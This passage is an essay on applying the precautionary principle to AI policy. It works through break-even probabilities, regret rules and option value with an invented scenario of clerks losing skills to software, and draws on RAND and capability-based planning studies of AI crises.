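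Hopster (2021) argues in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* that the greater the possible harm, the less evidence a precaution needs, but only after the harm has qualified as a realistic possibility. His example is the fear that 5G networks damage health. An enormous number of people are exposed, but without credible evidence the harm doesn't qualify as a realistic possibility, however large it would be.

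### Hansson's tests

Hansson offers two tests for ruling out mere possibilities. The first, the test of alternative effects, is to check whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Brain implants could let someone control another person's behaviour, but they could also restore movement to people with paralysis. The second, the test of alternative causes, is to check whether the harm is just as plausible without the action. Some people feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but Hansson replies that any useful new technology might do that, so the fear is no special reason to avoid nanotechnology.

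The clerk scenario does fairly well on both tests. The software could keep offices open when clerks are ill, but that doesn't cancel the harm, since offices could have this benefit and still train their clerks. Ordinary accounting programs might also cause clerks to lose some skill, but they still require someone who knows what belongs on an invoice, whereas AI can take over that judgement too. The claim "AI could make society worse" fails both tests, since AI could also make society better and society could get worse without it.

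For the arguments that survive, Hansson suggests considering how serious the possible harm is. He gives more weight to effects that are new, that have no clear limit in space or time, or that interfere with a complex system in balance. The harm has a clear limit when one office loses its clerks' skills, because other offices can help, but not when every office buys the same software.

These tests can also dismiss a warning too easily. Hansson counts an alternative effect as no less plausible than the feared one if nobody can tell which is more plausible. When people know very little, an unsupported hope can therefore be enough to dismiss an unsupported fear. He presents the tests as only a beginning, and they don't show how much a government should spend on the possibilities that remain.

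### The break-even probability

Suppose practice days would cost the country $2 billion, and losing the ability to work without the software would cost it $100 billion. Practice days would prevent 40 percent of that loss. *C* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the loss, *r* is the share of the loss that the precaution prevents, and *p* is the probability of the harm without the precaution.

Expected cost without the precaution = *pL*

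Expected cost with the precaution = *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

The precaution is worth its cost if the second figure is lower, which is true when *C* is less than *prL*. The break-even probability is therefore

*p*\* = *C* / (*rL*) = 2 / (0.4 × 100) = 0.05

Practice days are worth their cost on average if the chance of the harm is above 5 percent. An official who puts the chance at 10 percent and one who puts it at 40 percent can therefore support the same policy without settling their disagreement. An official who can say only that the chance is between 1 and 90 percent still can't decide, but she now knows to look for evidence on whether it is above 5 percent.

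This judgement can be wrong even when the probability is right, because the share of the loss that a precaution prevents is often just as uncertain. If practice days prevent only 10 percent of the loss, the break-even probability rises to 20 percent, and the officials who estimate the probability at 10 and 40 percent no longer agree on whether to hold them. A ministry therefore needs to test the precaution as well as survey experts about the danger.

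The cost must also include any harm the precaution might do. Suppose practice days have a 1 percent chance of causing a failure that costs $100 billion. That adds $1 billion to their expected cost and raises the break-even probability to 7.5 percent. The calculation accounts for Sunstein's objection in this way, since a risk created by a precaution raises the probability needed to justify it but doesn't automatically rule it out. Other benefits lower that probability. If practice days carried no such risk and also saved $1 billion by helping offices cope with ordinary breakdowns, they would break even at 2.5 percent.

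The calculation is least reliable when the loss is enormous. If the loss were $100 trillion, practice days would break even at a probability of 1 in 20,000. Nobody can tell whether an unprecedented social harm has a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, so almost any frightening story might seem to justify the practice days. Hopster's requirement that a possibility be realistic prevents people from justifying any expense by imagining a larger disaster.

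A crude cut-off can exclude too much, though. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the United Kingdom's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. The two-year limit could exclude a harm that takes twenty years to build up, even if that harm were nearly certain.

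### Three policies in three scenarios

So far the harm has had only one size, but the next table uses the three endings of the clerk scenario. If the ministry does nothing, *adaptation* brings no loss, *slow erosion* costs $40 billion and *collapse* costs $100 billion. The expected costs assume that these endings have chances of 95, 4 and 1 percent, respectively. Practice days cost $2 billion and prevent 40 percent of either loss. A legal limit on software costs $35 billion and prevents 90 percent. All the figures are invented. The table shows costs in billions of dollars, so lower is better.

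| Policy | Adaptation | Slow erosion | Collapse | Expected cost | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 100 | **2.6** | 100 | 55 |
| Practice days | 2 | 26 | 62 | 3.6 | 62 | **17** |
| Limit on software | 35 | 39 | 45 | 35.3 | **45** | 35 |

A policy's regret in a scenario is its cost minus the cost of the best policy for that scenario. If collapse comes, the limit costs 45 and doing nothing costs 100, so doing nothing has a regret of 55. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the policy whose greatest regret is smallest.

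The best policy differs under each rule. Doing nothing is best on expected cost, the limit is best in the worst case, and practice days are best on regret. If the chances were 80, 15 and 5 percent instead, the expected costs would be 11.0, 8.6 and 36.1, so practice days would also be best on expected cost. The other two columns would stay the same because they don't depend on probability.

One weakness of the worst-case rule is that it would require the $35 billion limit even if the chance of collapse were one in a million. Its result also depends heavily on which scenarios people have written. If a critic adds a scenario in which the limit ruins exporters and costs $70 billion, while the other policies cost little, the rule would require practice days instead. Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes matters because without it, anyone could determine the policy by imagining a bad enough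 disaster.

The two rules can even differ on which option is cautious. In Hansson's example, retold by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lake is dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake would recover anyway, or might fail to save it. In each case the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5, adding the chemical has a worst case of 17, compared with 12 for doing nothing. But the greatest regret from adding it is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson considers it more precautionary to leave the lake alone, while the economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer the regret rule because it gives some weight to missed benefits. Steel concludes that the precautionary principle can't be both rules.

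The ministry can choose practice days without settling which rule is right. They come first or second in every column, and at the lower odds they cost only about $1 billion more than doing nothing. That is a good reason to choose them if officials can't agree on the odds or on how much caution they want.

### When to wait

The ministry could also wait until it knows more. Waiting is valuable if new information could change the decision and the ministry will still be able to act on it. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more, avoiding choices they can't undo has extra value, known as option value.

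Suppose again that the only possible harm is a loss of $100 billion, with a 5 percent chance. A crash programme to retrain clerks would cost $15 billion and prevent $35 billion of the loss. Starting it now is better than doing nothing only if the chance of the harm is at least 43 percent, but the programme would be worthwhile if the ministry knew the harm was coming. Surprise tests costing $0.1 billion would provide that warning. If colleges close their clerical courses in the meantime, however, some teachers will have left, and the programme will prevent only $25 billion of the loss. Keeping the courses open costs another $0.4 billion.

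| Plan | Cost if the harm isn't coming | Cost if it is | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Retrain clerks now | 15 | 80 | 18.25 |
| Test offices, and retrain clerks if necessary | 0.1 | 90.1 | 4.6 |
| Test offices, keep courses open, and retrain clerks if necessary | 0.5 | 80.5 | **4.5** |

Waiting is better than retraining clerks immediately, but the best plan is to spend some money on being able to act later. If the chance of harm were 20 percent, the retraining courses would save $1.6 billion more than they cost. These figures are based on the assumption that the tests always give a warning in time. If the tests missed half of the real cases, the plan to prepare for later action would have an expected cost of $5 billion, no better than doing nothing.

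If clerks could recover their skills quickly, the ministry could safely wait for the damage to appear and then repair it. But if the harm is slow and irreversible, the last chance to act may pass unnoticed before anyone can see the damage. On the table's figures, retraining clerks now beats the last plan only if the chance of harm is above about 97 percent, because the ministry can still retrain them later. If this were its last chance, the threshold would fall to 43 percent, because waiting for better evidence would mean never retraining them.

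Irreversibility can also be a reason to hold back. If a strict limit drives software companies out of the country, they may not return when the ministry repeals it. "Irreversible" also often means slow to repair. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Steel uses the word for damage that takes a long time to recover from, and asks how long is too long. The ministry would do better to estimate how many years it would take to train new teachers, and whether offices could manage until then.

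### From monitoring to restriction

Precaution comes in degrees. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* calls it a "continuous variable". The next table ranks the ministry's measures by the probability at which they break even, on the assumption that each measure also provides the benefits of the cheaper ones. Practice days, for example, produce test results and keep teachers employed. The shares for the first two measures allow for the cost of retraining.

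| Measure | Cost (billions) | Share of loss prevented | Break-even against doing nothing | Break-even against the measure above | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise tests | $0.1 | 10% | 1% | 1% | A coherent scenario with some support for its early steps |
| Tests and college courses | $0.5 | 20% | 2.5% | 4% | A study showing that skill fades in some workplaces |
| Practice days | $2 | 40% | 5% | 7.5% | Falling test results in several industries |
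| Limit on software | $35 | 90% | 39% | 66% | Signs that the harm is under way and that practice days aren't stopping it |

The fifth column is the better guide because it puts Steel's efficiency requirement into numbers. Practice days would already prevent 40 percent of the loss for $2 billion. The limit would cost another $33 billion to prevent another 50 percent, which is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 66 percent. A campaigner who puts that chance at 50 percent could argue for the limit because it breaks even at 39 percent, but that figure ignores what practice days would already prevent.

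The last column is a judgement, since nobody can calculate from one workplace study that the probability is 4 percent. It does show that it would be unreasonable for a ministry to demand national evidence before running surprise tests, because the tests are how it would collect that evidence. It would also be unreasonable to limit software after reading a single scenario, because the limits would cost $35 billion and have only a story to support them.

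### Unequal costs and too much precaution

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues examine the common argument that we should prepare early for very capable AI because preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much. Too little preparation could leave dangerous systems without safeguards. If governments prepare in the 2020s and such AI arrives only in 2050, they will still have gained expertise and ways to test AI systems.

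Sarma and colleagues object that this argument can justify almost any amount of spending, because a supporter can always point to a possible catastrophe. The argument is also stronger for inexpensive measures, such as building expertise, than for strict rules. If the danger never appears, the expertise is still useful, but a badly designed rule continues to do harm. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, restrictions can weaken the use of AI for defence, and barriers to open development can leave power with a few leading laboratories. This concentration of power matters especially for gradual disempowerment, because a rule meant to protect people's influence could help shift it to a few companies.

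The report's recommendations mostly agree with the ranking. It recommends investing in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of trends and forums for international coordination, because these are useful whether very capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. According to the report, aggressive safety requirements in the near term make sense only if very capable AI is close, and governments should say openly when a policy depends on such an assumption.

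Dangerous capabilities are an exception. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so Sarma and colleagues say security measures should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. A strict measure may therefore be reasonable before any harm has begun. The ministry's ranking requires signs of harm before a strict measure because clerical skill fades slowly enough to try cheaper remedies first. The ranking shouldn't be applied to dangers that could strike within days.

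Some people argue from history that governments should lean towards caution. Steel finds many cases in which a lack of precaution led to severe harm and relatively few in which excessive precaution blocked or delayed a useful technology. Asbestos is a well-known example of too little precaution. By the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. But errors of excessive precaution are harder to see because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. Steel's comparison is therefore good evidence that governments often act too late, but weaker evidence that they seldom act too strictly.

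Caution can also build up without anyone intending it. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that Steel's approach would count a harm two or three times, because cautious scientists would report to regulators who then apply a cautious rule. Suppose the best estimate of a harm's probability is 2 percent. An analyst reports 4 percent to be safe, and an official doubles that for the same reason. Practice days that were not worthwhile at 2 percent now look worthwhile at 8 percent, though each adjustment might have been reasonable alone. The ministry can avoid this by asking analysts for their best estimate and adding any safety margin once, openly.

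### Planning for abilities instead of events

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues proposed that governments prepare for AI crises by identifying the capabilities they would need in many different crises, without first estimating how likely each one is. Defence and emergency planners already use this approach, called capability-based planning. The paper contrasts it with British pandemic planning. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms could spread a disease, as they did with COVID-19.

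The paper covers four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber threats. Within each class, Mengesha and colleagues varied features such as whether someone intended the outcome, which produced 28 scenarios. They assessed 65 government capabilities against each scenario, judging whether the capability would help, how effective it would be, what harm it might do to others and whether anything could replace it. They then ranked the capabilities by five rules. One rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without backfiring, and another counts only the most severe scenarios in which it helps and nothing could replace it.

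Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. If a full study found the same, a government could begin coordinating before deciding how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution in advance for each class of crisis and checking the government's working relationships with AI companies and allies. Both steps would cost little, which supports doing this kind of preparation first.

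The support is limited, because Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they describe the particular ranking as tentative. The rules may also agree partly because four of the five require a capability to be at least moderately effective, though each adds other conditions, such as limited harm to third parties or the lack of a substitute. The fifth rule counts only capabilities that stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system qualified in 32 percent. A government that bought only the cheap measures would be well coordinated but might be unable to stop a crisis.

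The study also favoured crises with clear triggering events, which gradual harms lack, and its method doesn't specify when a government should pay for a capability. But its finding that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once is directly relevant to slow harms. A government with only some of those capabilities might effectively have none, and ranking measures one at a time misses this.

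The same could be true of the clerks. If customers' computers accept only electronic invoices, clerks who can write invoices by hand are no use in a software failure. Spending $2 billion on practice days would then prevent none of the loss on its own, and neither would spending $1 billion on a scheme that lets customers accept paper. If the two together prevented 40 percent of the loss, they would break even at a probability of 7.5 percent. But each would look worthless if the ministry assessed it separately.
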